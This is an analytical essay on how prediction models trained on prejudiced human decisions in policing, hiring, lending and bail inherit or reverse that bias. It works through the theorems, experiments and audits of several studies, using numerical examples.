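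The human may also face a limit. Suppose an officer stops 100 Black and 100 white pedestrians with record x and has time to search 50 of the 200. Without prejudice, the bar is 0.3 for everyone, and the officer searches 25 from each group. With τ = 0.1, the officer keeps to 50 searches by raising the white bar to 0.35 and lowering the Black bar to 0.25. The model then learns scores of 0.375 for Black pedestrians and 0.125 for white ones. The gap is 0.25, the same as without the limit, but half of it now comes from more lenient treatment of white pedestrians. Rambachan and Roth's simulation with New York police data also fixes the total number of searches, so both groups' bars move.

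### Many officers, one model

Training data usually come from many people, some more prejudiced than others. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), Goncalves and Mello estimate that 42% of Florida Highway Patrol officers discriminated against minority drivers when deciding who got a discount on a speeding ticket.

If a police force had the same mix for searches, with 42% of officers at τ = 0.1 and the rest at 0, the first group would search Black pedestrians with record x at a rate of 50% and the second at 25%. A model trained on all the decisions would learn the average, 0.42 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.25, or about 0.36. This assumes that both groups make equally many stops per officer and meet similar people. If the prejudiced officers make 60% of the stops, the score rises to 0.40, because the model averages over decisions, not officers.

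The theorem still holds for such a pool, because making any one officer more prejudiced can only raise the average. But replacing the officers with the model would spread the effect of prejudice more evenly. Every Black pedestrian with this record would get a score somewhat above 0.25, including those who would have met an unprejudiced officer.

The features the developer records affect where the prejudice appears in the model's predictions. If the prejudiced officers mostly work in one precinct and the data include the location of each stop, the model will learn a lower bar for that precinct and leave the others nearly unaffected. Goncalves and Mello find that moving officers between locations based on their lenience could reduce the overall disparity. But a model trained before the officers moved would keep applying the lower bar to their old precinct until someone retrained it.

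### Direction and level

Theorem 2 describes how scores change with τ, but it does not compare the scores of Black and white pedestrians. Suppose Black pedestrians with record x have assessed probabilities spread between 0 and 0.3, and τ = 0.05. The officer searches those above 0.25, and the model learns a score of about 0.17. White pedestrians, whose assessed probabilities go up to 0.4, have a higher score of 0.25, so the model appears lenient towards Black pedestrians even though an unprejudiced officer would have searched almost none of them.

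For the same reason, nobody can work out τ from the scores. Suppose a model gives Black pedestrians with record x a score of 0.35 and white ones 0.25. In the first example, a taste-based prejudice of τ = 0.04 would produce this gap. The gap would be the same if the officer had no such taste but believed that, among people who look and act alike, Black pedestrians are 4 percentage points more likely to be carrying contraband. Whether or not that belief is true, adding 0.04 to every estimate for Black pedestrians has the same effect on searches as lowering the threshold for searching them by 0.04.

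A model trained on human decisions copies statistical discrimination as readily as taste-based discrimination, whether or not the beliefs behind it are accurate. Training on the decisions of people with no taste for discrimination (τ = 0) therefore does not guarantee equal scores.

The theorem also assumes that people do not change their behaviour in response to the police. Rambachan and Roth point out that some earlier economic models of police searches do allow for this. If Black pedestrians expect more searches, some may stop carrying contraband. Suppose τ rises from 0 to 0.1, and their assessed probabilities of carrying contraband shrink from a range of 0–0.4 to 0–0.25. The score then falls from 0.25 to 0.20, although the officer has become more prejudiced.

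Prejudice at an earlier stage could have a similar effect. With τ = 0.1, an officer who stops 100 Black pedestrians with record x searches 50 of them. Suppose the officer also stops another 100 whom an unprejudiced officer would have let pass, and searches none of them because they are obviously low-risk. The search rate drops to 50 out of 200, or 0.25, which is the rate for white pedestrians, so the needless stops make the searches look fair. This is a concern for police data because the full population in such data is everyone the police chose to stop.

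The theorem is about the ideal score in a model that includes group membership as an input. Rambachan and Roth give no theory of how limited data affect the result, so it helps to look at algorithms trained on actual choices.

### Algorithms trained on hurried choices

A direct test would compare similar people making the same decisions with more and less prejudice. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tried to create this difference by rushing some people. Research in psychology suggests that snap decisions are more prejudiced than slow ones, so rushing people should act like an increase in τ.

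Their subjects chose a few films to watch from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned reviewer name, such as "Amanda A.", that signalled race and gender. The films were therefore equally good, on average, whoever seemed to recommend them. Half the subjects had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. The others had 5 minutes, were told that this was not much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds.

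The first experiment had 981 American subjects. Those without time pressure chose films from their own group (people who shared their race or gender) slightly more often than other films. The difference was 1.4 percentage points in the paper's text and 0.9 points in its regression table. Under time pressure it was about 3 points, compared with a base rate of around 18%.

Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of other subjects. Both used a decision label, whether the subject had picked the film. As Theorem 2 would lead us to expect, the algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group films further above the rest, by 2.7 places compared with about 1 place for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

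A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to reconcile with the theory. Own-group films had an advantage of 0.8 points among unhurried subjects and 0.5 among hurried ones, neither statistically different from zero. Yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices again favoured own-group films more than the one trained on unhurried choices, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9.

Agan and colleagues argue that algorithms average away much of the random variation in individual choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect. They add that ranking can turn small differences in predicted choices into larger differences in position. This could explain why a gap appeared in the rankings but not in the choices, though it does not explain why hurry widened the gap only in the rankings.

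Chance seems a likely explanation. Each algorithm in the second experiment learned from only about 260 people. An algorithm trained on so few will pick up some accidental differences between groups and repeat them in every ranking it produces. The reported standard errors appear to show how consistently a given algorithm favoured one group, not how much the result would change if it were trained on different people. The same caution applies to the first experiment, although there the human choices did shift in the expected direction.

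A larger repeat may settle this. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a trial registration with the same title as the paper, describes two runs with 1,600 white men each. The hurried subjects get 5 minutes in one run and 1 minute in the other, because the researchers do not know how fast people must work before they act automatically. The registration had no results as of its last update in July 2025.

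In a third experiment, Agan and colleagues tested how a biased ranking affects the next round of choices. They gave new subjects, again white men and all in a hurry, either a randomly ordered list of films or one ranked by an algorithm trained on the second experiment's hurried choices. The algorithm put own-group films about 8 places higher. Subjects favoured own-group films by 0.8 points with the random list and by 4.3 points with the ranked one. People start at the top of a list and often stop before the end, so a film near the bottom has little chance of being chosen. An algorithm retrained on these choices would have a larger gap to copy than before.

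### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues also examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people said they gave more thought to adding a friend than to interacting with a post. If Facebook trains both algorithms on users' behaviour, News Feed should therefore have the larger bias.

In the American audit, 662 users shared their screens on a video call, looked at the first 60 posts in their feed, and rated how much they wanted to see each one that came from a person. The researchers recorded each poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. This effect is fairly large, since a post that the user wanted to see one standard deviation more ranked only 1.69 places higher. Users rated own-race and other-race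 posts nearly the same.

The team also checked friend suggestions for 436 of the users and found no detectable advantage for people of the user's own race. An audit of 200 Hindu and Muslim users in India found a similar News Feed result, an advantage of 1.11 places for people of the user's own religion. The Indian estimate for friend suggestions was close to zero but too imprecise to rule out an advantage of 0.8 places.

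These results fit the theory, but the audits cannot isolate the effect of hurry as the first lab experiment did. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, and Facebook has not disclosed exactly what they predict. The audits also adjust for different user ratings, which are how much users wanted to see a post and how familiar they were with a suggested friend. If people tend to know more people of their own race, adjusting for familiarity could remove some of the bias that the audit was meant to detect.

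One further comparison, which Agan and colleagues take as a sign that users add their own bias to the algorithm's, is weaker than it looks. Own-race friends wrote 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed but 59.9% of the posts that users had recently liked or commented on. The 50.5% seems to be a share of all posts, including those by companies. Among posts by people, the paper's figures imply that own-race friends wrote about 63% of those in the top ten and 60% of those in the whole sample. If users mostly interact with posts by people, we would expect a figure of about 59.9% even if they had no racial preference.

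## Why can predicting the outcome have the opposite effect?

A police department could train its model on what officers found instead of on whom they searched. The label is then Y, and the developer can use only the selected sample. Rambachan and Roth prove in Theorem 1 that with this label, more prejudice lowers the model's scores for Black pedestrians, an effect called bias reversal.

The opposite effect occurs because officers search the pedestrians who look most suspicious to them. Those pedestrians are riskier, on average, than others with the same record, so a model trained on them overestimates the risk of everyone else. A prejudiced officer is less selective about which Black pedestrians to search. The Black pedestrians in the data are then more representative of those the officer stopped, so the model overestimates Black pedestrians' risk by less.

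### The falling average

In the policing example, Black pedestrians with record x have assessed probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, and c = 0.3. Suppose the officer's assessments are accurate. An unprejudiced officer searches everyone between 0.3 and 0.4 and finds contraband on 35% of them, so the model learns a score of 0.35. An officer with τ = 0.1 also searches the people between 0.2 and 0.3, 25% of whom carry contraband. The share of successful searches drops to 30%, and so does the score. At τ = 0.3 the officer searches everyone, and the score equals the true average of 0.20.

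The general proof works the same way. The score is the average assessed probability among people who reach the bar:

score = E[p | p ≥ c − τ, X = x, R = 1].

When the threshold for a search falls, every newly searched person has a lower p than everyone the officer was already searching, so the average p among those searched cannot rise. White pedestrians' scores again stay the same. Rambachan and Roth split the score into μ, the true average for everyone with that record, and an excess that comes from selection. The excess is never negative, and it reaches zero when τ is as large as c.

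If the distribution of p is smooth, we can also work out how fast the score falls. Write b for the bar, c − τ. A small increase in τ lowers the score at the rate

[f(b) / (1 − F(b))] × (score − b).

The fraction compares the number of people right at the bar with the number above it, and the bracket at the end is how much less risky the people at the bar are than the average searched person. At τ = 0 in the example, the formula gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so raising τ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.05.

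### Hiring

In hiring, prejudice shrinks the disadvantaged group's part of the sample instead of enlarging it, but the model still becomes more favourable to the group. In the earlier example, applicants with a certain record have chances of doing well spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, with a true average of 0.70. An unprejudiced recruiter hires those above 0.6, and 75% of them do well. A recruiter with τ = 0.1 hires members of the disadvantaged group only if they are above 0.7, and 80% of those hired do well. At τ = 0.2 the figure is 85%. The few group members a prejudiced recruiter hires are unusually strong, and the model predicts their success rate for everyone in the group with the same record.

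More prejudice moves the model's accuracy in opposite directions in the two examples. In policing, it lowers the score for Black pedestrians towards the true value. In hiring, it raises the disadvantaged group's score from 0.05 above the true value to 0.15 above it. Rambachan and Roth also distinguish a prediction's statistical error from how favourable it is.

In the hiring case, the amount of data also shrinks as τ rises. Of 100 such applicants, the recruiter hires 75 at τ = 0, 25 at τ = 0.2 and none at τ = 0.3. Theorem 1 describes the ideal score and applies only where the human selected somebody. If the firm has never hired anyone from the group with this record, the model has to extrapolate from other people, and the theorem does not predict which way this will shift the score.

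The reversal works against a group that the recruiter favours. With τ = −0.1, the bar for the group is 0.5, so the recruiter hires everyone with this record and the model learns a score of 0.70. Applicants from the other group keep their score of 0.75. An employer that practised affirmative action could therefore end up with a model that rates the favoured group below equally qualified applicants.

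### Counting the unsearched as innocent

Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 3 shows that training on the compound label Y·S leads to inheritance, not another reversal, even though the label contains the outcome. The label is 0 for anyone the officer did not search. An extra search can change it from 0 to 1, if the officer finds something, but never from 1 to 0. More searches of Black pedestrians therefore mean more recorded contraband and higher scores.

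In the policing example, the compound score is the share of people the officer searched multiplied by the share of those searches that succeeded:

| Prejudice (τ) | Share searched | Outcome score | Compound score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.0875 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both scores end at 0.20, the true average, because at τ = 0.3 the officer searches everyone and no outcomes are missing. We assume white pedestrians carry contraband just as often, but their scores stay at the values in the top row. The model therefore rates Black pedestrians more than twice as risky as white pedestrians when trained on the compound label, but rates white pedestrians as riskier when trained on the outcome label. Both labels give the correct score for Black pedestrians, so the gap comes entirely from errors in the scores for white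 pedestrians.

Compound labels are a known problem in medicine. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how developers often record untested patients as not having the disease. If doctors test some groups less than others at the same level of risk, the labels for those groups contain more errors. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) defines the recorded label as the true outcome times the testing decision, which is Y·S in different notation.

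Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the sick patients in the first group but 40% in the second. If the tests are accurate, the records show disease rates of 16% and 8%. A hospital that used an algorithm trained on these records to decide who needs attention would continue to neglect the second group.

### A changed label or a changed sample

The results for the three labels are:

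| Label | Sample | As prejudice grows |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (Y) | Selected sample | Bias reversal |
| Decision (S) | Full population | Bias inheritance |
| Compound (Y·S) | Full population | Bias inheritance |

Prejudice changes the decision and compound labels, but when a model is trained on the outcome label, prejudice changes only who is in the data. The corrupted labels and skewed samples that Barocas and Selbst warned about can therefore bias a model in opposite directions.

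### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth illustrate the three results with data from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which police stopped pedestrians and sometimes searched them. They use records from 2008 to 2013 and report over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. (The number of stops looks too high. NYCLU (2019), a briefing by the New York Civil Liberties Union, has yearly counts that add up to about 3.1 million. This should not affect the simulation, which uses only the searches.)

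The simulation requires unobservables, meaning information that the officer can observe but the model is not given. Rambachan and Roth use the reasons police recorded for each stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", as these unobservables (U) and leave them out of the final models. The models' inputs include race and the recorded features X, such as age, sex, build, time and location.

They kept only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people and split them randomly into two parts. On the first part, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts contraband from X, U and race. They used it to estimate the risk of each person in the second part, then relabeled people as not searched if their estimated risk was at or below a bar set for their race. The difference between the white and Black bars is τ. They chose the bars so that half of the people always stayed labeled as searched,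 while the Black share of that half ranged from 80% to 95%. They then trained a model on each of the three labels and counted how many Black people were in the riskier half of its predictions.

The effects were in the predicted directions. As τ rose, the number of Black people in the riskier half fell under the outcome label and rose under the decision and compound labels.

Because the number of searches is fixed, both groups' bars move, as they did for the officer who had time for only 50 searches. In that example, setting τ = 0.1 changes the outcome scores from 0.35 for both groups to 0.325 for Black pedestrians and 0.375 for white pedestrians. Half of this gap comes from the rise in white pedestrians' scores, which Theorem 1 holds constant. The simulation ranks both groups together, so its measure cannot separate this rise from the fall in Black pedestrians' scores.

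The simulation includes only people whom real officers searched. Its "full population" therefore leaves out about nine in ten of the people whom police stopped, and any prejudice in the real searches remains in the data even when the simulated τ is zero. The simulated officers also follow the decision rule by construction. The simulation shows that the directions of the effects in the theorems hold with a finite dataset, a simple logistic regression and realistic relationships between the recorded features and U. It can't show whether real officers choose whom to search in this way, or how much information their hunches add to the recorded features.

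### When the reversal fails

Bias reversal requires the human to know something useful that is missing from the data. If the officer sees only race and the recorded features, the people searched are no riskier than others of the same race with the same record. Prejudice then affects which records have any searches at all, but not the score for a record that does. The score also does not change if the officer sees more but the extra information doesn't help predict who has contraband, because the additional people a prejudiced officer searches carry it as often as the rest. Real decision-makers may well be like this. *Hiring as Exploration* finds that one firm's recruiters did not select well on traits missing from the data.

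Random errors are also a bigger threat to reversal than to inheritance. Suppose 100 Black pedestrians have a true risk of 0.1 and another 100 have a true risk of 0.3, all with the same record. The officer misjudges each person's risk by 0.2, too high or too low with equal chance. An unprejudiced officer, with the bar at 0.3, searches the half of each group who seem riskier than they are, and finds contraband on 20 of 100. With τ = 0.2 the bar falls to 0.1, and the officer searches all the high-risk people but still only half of the low-risk ones, finding contraband on 35 of 150. The score rises from 0.20 to 0.23 because the prejudiced officer also searches riskier-than-average people whom the unprejudiced officer missed by mistake.

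Rambachan and Roth's Proposition 1 rules out such cases. It requires the errors to be unrelated to the outcome and to U, and to have an increasing hazard, which roughly means that their distribution thins out faster and faster towards its upper end. A bell curve meets the hazard condition, but the errors of an officer who makes either a large mistake in one direction or a large mistake in the other do not.

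Theorem 1 also assumes that nobody's prejudice affects the recorded outcome, Y. An officer who plants evidence on Black pedestrians, or ignores what white pedestrians are carrying, corrupts Y, as does a manager who writes unfair performance reviews. The theorem further assumes that the developer does not correct for the selection. A developer who recovered the true average would give both groups a score of 0.20 at every level of τ, so the algorithm would neither reverse nor inherit the discrimination.

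A correction of this kind provides a rough check on the size of the reversal in practice. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) examines bail hearings in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants. Researchers can see whether a defendant misses a court date or is arrested again only if the defendant is released. A model trained on the released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

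The city assigns judges to cases almost at random, and some release far more people than others. This let Arnold and colleagues extrapolate to what would have happened if judges had released everyone. This correction for selection reduced the model's squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. If judges had held Black defendants to a stricter standard and had been good at spotting hidden risk, the released Black defendants would have been unusually safe. The uncorrected model would then have underestimated Black defendants' risk more than white defendants', and the correction should have widened the gap.

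So any reversal in these data was probably small. This is not a clean test of Theorem 1, though, because the theorem is about models that have race as an input, and this model did not. The study also shows that a model trained on outcomes can be harsher on the disadvantaged group. Nearly all of the model's inputs contributed to the gap. For example, Black defendants more often had a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

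### Favourable is not the same as fair

Theorem 1 compares a model trained on a prejudiced officer's searches with one trained on an unprejudiced officer's. The second model is a poor standard of fairness because it overestimates everyone's risk. In the example, it gives a score of 0.35 to people whose true risk is 0.20.

If the department searches everyone whose score is at least 0.3, the same bar the unprejudiced officer used, it will search every pedestrian with record x, while the officer searched only a quarter of them. More generally, when τ = 0, every record for which the officer ever searched anyone gets a score high enough for a search, because an average of probabilities that are all above a bar is also above it. The officer's hunches kept most people from being searched, but the automated rule has no access to those hunches.

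At τ = 0.2 the Black score is 0.25, and the same rule selects all of the white pedestrians with this record for a search and none of the Black ones, although both groups are equally likely to carry contraband. That is hard to call fair either. The Black score is low only because the officer who produced the data searched three-quarters of these Black pedestrians.

Rambachan and Roth argue that if a rule trained on prejudiced searches is unfair to Black pedestrians, a rule trained on unprejudiced searches is at least as unfair to them, because it searches more of them and treats white pedestrians the same as the first rule does. They do not take a position on whether any of these rules is fair.

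### Fairness corrections can bring the bias back

Developers often adjust a model to treat groups more equally, but Rambachan and Roth do not analyze such adjustments. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that an adjustment checked only on the selected sample can fail and leave the same group at a disadvantage.

They focus on a standard called equal opportunity, which for loans requires the model to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. A developer can meet this standard by giving each group its own approval cutoff. But the bank learns whether applicants are creditworthy only if it lends to them.

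Suppose each group has 100 creditworthy applicants, with accurate credit scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. In the past, the bank lent to all 100 in the advantaged group, but only to the 50 in the disadvantaged group who scored above 0.7. The developer now wants to approve 80% of creditworthy people in each group. Among the past borrowers in the bank's data, a cutoff of 0.58 approves 80 of 100 in the advantaged group, and a cutoff of 0.74 approves 40 of 50 in the disadvantaged group, so the model passes its fairness check. But among all creditworthy applicants, it approves 80 of 100 in the advantaged group and only 40 of 100 in the disadvantaged group.

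Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The bank gave creditworthy people with middling scores a chance if they were in the advantaged group, so they appear in the data and lower that group's cutoff. Similar people in the disadvantaged group are missing from the data. More prejudice by the bank therefore makes the model worse for the disadvantaged group, even though the model is trained on outcomes. If the bank had been harsher and required a score of 0.8 from that group, the model's cutoff for them would be 0.82 and it would approve only 20 of the 100.

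This does not contradict Theorem 1. In Kallus and Zhou's loan and police examples, selection depends only on recorded features, so unobservables cannot inflate anyone's score. The scores are accurate, and the harm comes from where the developer sets the cutoffs.

They also tried this on the stop-and-frisk data, with a model that predicts whether someone stopped on suspicion of having a weapon has one. They adjusted the model so that it targeted 11% of the innocent people in each group in the data. They then reweighted the data to match the racial make-up of each precinct's residents. The share of innocent people targeted was still 11% for white people, but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

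I would not read these as estimates of what would happen on the street, because the reweighting assumes that residents otherwise have the same features as the people police stopped in their precinct and racial group, including the officers' reasons for suspicion. Most residents are not doing anything an officer would write down as suspicious. The result still shows that a model can satisfy a fairness standard on police data and violate it on a population with a different mix of places and races.

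The problem persists when decisions repeat and people respond to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness over time.

### Which model earns more?

Employers care about performance, so they might still prefer the outcome label. Jin asks whether an outcome model or a decision model is more profitable when a prejudiced recruiter produced the data. In Jin's setup, a firm uses one of these models to score applicants from the disadvantaged group. It treats the score as the chance that an applicant is qualified, and hires anyone it expects to profit from.

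Jin proves that there is a single level of past prejudice at which the firm earns the same with either model. The firm earns more with the outcome model if past prejudice is below that level, and more with the decision model if it is above. The outcome model's inflated scores lead the firm to hire too many unqualified people, and this gets worse as the recruiter becomes more prejudiced, whereas the decision model's scores go down. In the extreme, the firm hires everyone with the outcome model and nobody with the decision model, and hiring nobody costs it nothing.

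An example shows where the switch can happen. As before, a good hire earns 2 and a bad one loses 3, so the firm hires anyone with a score above 0.6. Suppose 100 applicants have a strong record, with chances of doing well spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, and 200 have a weak record, with chances spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. The firm would earn 50 in total by hiring everyone with a strong record and lose 100 by hiring everyone with a weak one. Apart from prejudice, the recruiter has the same payoffs as the firm. τ is on the probability scale.

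| Recruiter's prejudice (τ) | Outcome scores (strong, weak) | Profit | Decision scores (strong, weak) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.70, 0.55 | 50 | 1.00, 0.83 | −50 |
| 0 | 0.75, 0.70 | −50 | 0.75, 0.33 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.80, 0.75 | −50 | 0.50, 0.17 | 0 |

The outcome model wins only in the top row, where the recruiter strongly favours the group. Even data from an unprejudiced recruiter make it unprofitable. The reason is the same as for the police cutoff: the recruiter hired only people above 0.6, so the average for any record with a hire is above 0.6, and the firm hires everyone. When the firm and the recruiter value hires equally, the switching point in Jin's theorem therefore cannot be above τ = 0. "Beyond one level of prejudice" may include no prejudice at all. (It also means that the outcome model's profit stops falling once it hires everyone, although Jin describes it as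 strictly decreasing.)

The theorem assumes that hiring every applicant would lose money, that better records and better interviews both indicate better applicants, and that both models' scores rise with the strength of the record. It also assumes that, at high levels of prejudice, the applicants whom only the outcome model accepts are unprofitable on average. Jin does not prove this last condition in general, but knows of no continuous distribution that violates it. It held in simulations with normal, exponential and gamma distributions, and simulations with two discrete distributions gave similar profit curves.

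The assumption that matters most in practice is that the firm compares the decision score with the break-even chance of being qualified. There is no good reason to do this, because a decision score is the chance that the recruiter would have hired someone. In Jin's model, the record is a single number and both scores rise with it, so the two models rank the disadvantaged applicants in the same order. A firm that filled a fixed number of posts from this group would hire the same people and earn the same profit with either model, so the decision model's advantage comes entirely from hiring fewer people.

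A firm that knew the true averages, 0.70 for the strong record and 0.50 for the weak one, would hire only the applicants with the strong record and earn 50 at every level of τ. The firm's best option is therefore to correct the outcome scores for selection, if it can.

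## Is the copy more or less biased than the person?

In their inheritance results, Rambachan and Roth compare a model trained on a prejudiced officer's decisions with one trained on a fairer officer's. A police department considering replacing the prejudiced officer with a model needs to compare the model with that officer instead. A model that inherits the officer's prejudice may discriminate either more or less than the officer does.

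### How a cutoff turns a tendency into a rule

If the department trained a model on the officer's decisions and searched each person with a probability equal to the model's score, it would reproduce the officer's search rates for both groups, and therefore the gap between them. In practice, departments are more likely to search people whose scores exceed a cutoff. A developer who wants the model's decisions to match the officer's as often as possible would naturally set that cutoff at one half.

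In the policing example, the score for Black pedestrians with record x is 0.475 at τ = 0.09 and 0.525 at τ = 0.11. A copy with a cutoff of 0.5 therefore searches none of them at τ = 0.09 and all of them at τ = 0.11, although the officer's search rate rises by only 5 percentage points.

White pedestrians' score stays at 0.25, so the copy never searches them. The officer with τ = 0.09 searches Black pedestrians 22.5 percentage points more often than white ones, and the copy removes that gap. The officer with τ = 0.11 has a gap of 27.5 points, and the copy widens it to 100. Across many records, a copy will close some gaps and widen others. The total gap depends on how many people have a record for which the two groups' scores are on opposite sides of the cutoff.

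Ranking applicants for a fixed number of interviews can widen a racial gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose a recruiter interviews 30 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants with the same record. An algorithm trained to predict those decisions scores the white applicants higher, so if the employer again has 50 interviews to give, all 50 go to white applicants.

Those 20 Black applicants got interviews because of something outside the record. They may have impressed the recruiter for reasons that matter in the job, or the recruiter may have been in a good mood. The copy makes neither kind of exception, but those due to mood can leave useful information in the training data.

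### When noise corrects prejudice

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, models a recruiter who has two candidates and can interview only one. Suppose the better candidate would pass the interview with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.3, but the recruiter is prejudiced in favour of the weaker one. A candidate who passes earns the recruiter a bonus r, and choosing the favoured candidate brings a felt reward b. The better candidate's appeal also varies by a random amount η, which depends on things like the weather or a sports result. The recruiter chooses the better candidate if

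0.6r + η > 0.3r + b.

Let q be how often this happens. If r = 1 and b = 0.5, it happens when η is above 0.2. If η is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, q is about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.5, q is about 0.34. Except where the recruiter is unprejudiced, Cowgill's results are about recruiters who choose the better candidate no more than half the time.

The firm's data record who got an offer after the interview, but not who had an interview. An engineer who trains on these data uses the compound label, with the interview as S and passing it as Y. The better candidate must both be chosen for an interview and pass it, so their score is 0.6q. The favoured candidate's score is 0.3(1 − q). The model always picks the candidate with the higher score, so it picks the better candidate only if 0.6q > 0.3(1 − q), or q > 1/3. For any two pass rates p₁ (better) and p₀ (favoured),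 the threshold is p₀/(p₀ + p₁). The proofs are in an earlier version of the paper, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019).

| q | Recruiter's pass rate | Compound scores (better, favoured) | Compound model's pass rate | Decision model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.12, 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.18, 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
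| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.24, 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

At q = 0 the recruiter never makes an exception, and the model copies the recruiter perfectly (Proposition 2). At q = 0.2 and q = 0.3 the recruiter sometimes interviews the better candidate by luck. The model removes these exceptions, so it is more discriminatory and less successful than the recruiter (Proposition 4). At q = 0.4 there are enough exceptions for the better candidates' high pass rate to show up in the data. The model then picks the better candidate every time, and twice as many people pass as at q = 0.3 (Proposition 5).

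If the engineer trains the model only on the person's decisions, it scores the disfavoured candidate q and the favoured candidate 1 − q, so it picks the favoured candidate whenever q is below one half. This is true however well disfavoured candidates did when the person chose them, because the label records only the decision.

An engineer who knew which candidates had been interviewed could do better than either model by training on the outcome label. The recruiter's exceptions in this example are unrelated to merit, so interviewed candidates of the better type pass 60% of the time whatever q is. The new model would identify the better type once there were enough exceptions to estimate that rate. The threshold of 1/3 exists only because the compound label counts everyone without an interview as a failure.

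A recruiter whose choices are noisy but not prejudiced (b = 0) might choose the better candidate 80% of the time and have a pass rate of 0.54. The model trained on those choices picks the better candidate every time, which raises the pass rate to 0.60 (Proposition 3).

### Why this does not contradict bias inheritance

Rambachan and Roth prove in Theorem 3 that a model trained on the compound label inherits bias, yet Cowgill's model can correct it. Both results hold in an example with two recruiters, one with q = 0.45 and a more prejudiced one with q = 0.35. The better candidate scores 0.27 in a model trained on the first recruiter's data and 0.21 in one trained on the second's, so the score falls as prejudice grows. But the favoured candidate scores only 0.165 and 0.195, so both models pick the better candidate every time and treat that candidate better than either recruiter does.

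With an even more prejudiced recruiter, at q = 0.3, the better candidate's score drops to 0.18 and the favoured candidate's rises to 0.21. The model now never picks the better candidate, whom the recruiter picked 30% of the time. More prejudice in the data makes the model worse throughout, but it becomes worse than the recruiter only when q is below 1/3.

### How far the correction goes

The correction works in this example because the recruiter is prejudiced against people who are twice as likely to pass. If the two candidates are equally good, the threshold p₀/(p₀ + p₁) is one half, and any prejudice keeps q below it. An algorithm trained on a recruiter who chooses the disadvantaged candidate in 45% of such pairs will never choose that candidate. Cowgill's model therefore predicts that the copy will be more biased than the person when applicants are equally qualified, the case most people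 have in mind when they worry about discrimination.

Even above the threshold, some of the prejudice remains as a handicap. At q = 0.4, the better candidate, who passes 60% of the time, scores 0.24, the same as a favoured candidate who passes only 40% of the time. The model would therefore choose a favoured candidate who passes 45% of the time over the better one. According to Cowgill's Proposition 6, this handicap disappears only if the recruiter chooses at random, which no firm would want.

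Cowgill also argues that the more biased recruiters are, the less noise a model needs to correct them. This is true if "biased" means that the recruiters' mistakes do more harm. If the better candidate passed 90% of the time, for example, the threshold would fall from 1/3 to 1/4. It is false if "biased" means more prejudiced. For q to reach 1/3, the standard deviation of η has to be at least 0.46 when b = 0.5 and at least 0.93 when b = 0.7. In the proof in Cowgill's earlier version, q also falls as b rises. So I don't think the model supports the hopeful conclusion that a little noise is enough in a very prejudiced world.

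The noise can also come from differences between recruiters. Suppose a firm assigns pairs of candidates at random among five recruiters, two of whom always choose the better candidate and three the favoured one. Then q = 0.4, and a compound model corrects the choices of the three prejudiced recruiters. If only one of the five is unprejudiced, q = 0.2, and the model removes the only way better candidates were getting interviews. Cowgill similarly suggests that experts may be poor sources of training data because they tend to be more consistent and so make fewer informative exceptions.

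Developers who judge a model by how well it matches past decisions will tend to choose the wrong one. At q = 0.2, the model agrees with the recruiter in 80% of pairs and repeats the recruiter's prejudice, while the model that corrects the prejudice, at q = 0.4, agrees in only 40%. The administrators at St George's judged their program by how well it matched past decisions.

All of this assumes that the recruiter knows nothing useful beyond what is in the data, but bias reversal requires the opposite. If recruiters' exceptions reflect real insight, a model that drops them loses information and may select worse candidates than the recruiter would, even when it is less biased.

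### The hiring experiment

Cowgill tested an algorithm of this kind at a large company that was hiring software engineers in one location. The developers trained it to predict whether a candidate had received an offer, which is a compound label. They used four years of applications, with several hundred thousand cases and over a million variables, most of them counts of words in CVs. They did not adjust for who had been interviewed.

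Over roughly a year, the algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that around 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 automatically got an interview. The other half went through the usual human screening, as did everyone with a lower score. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

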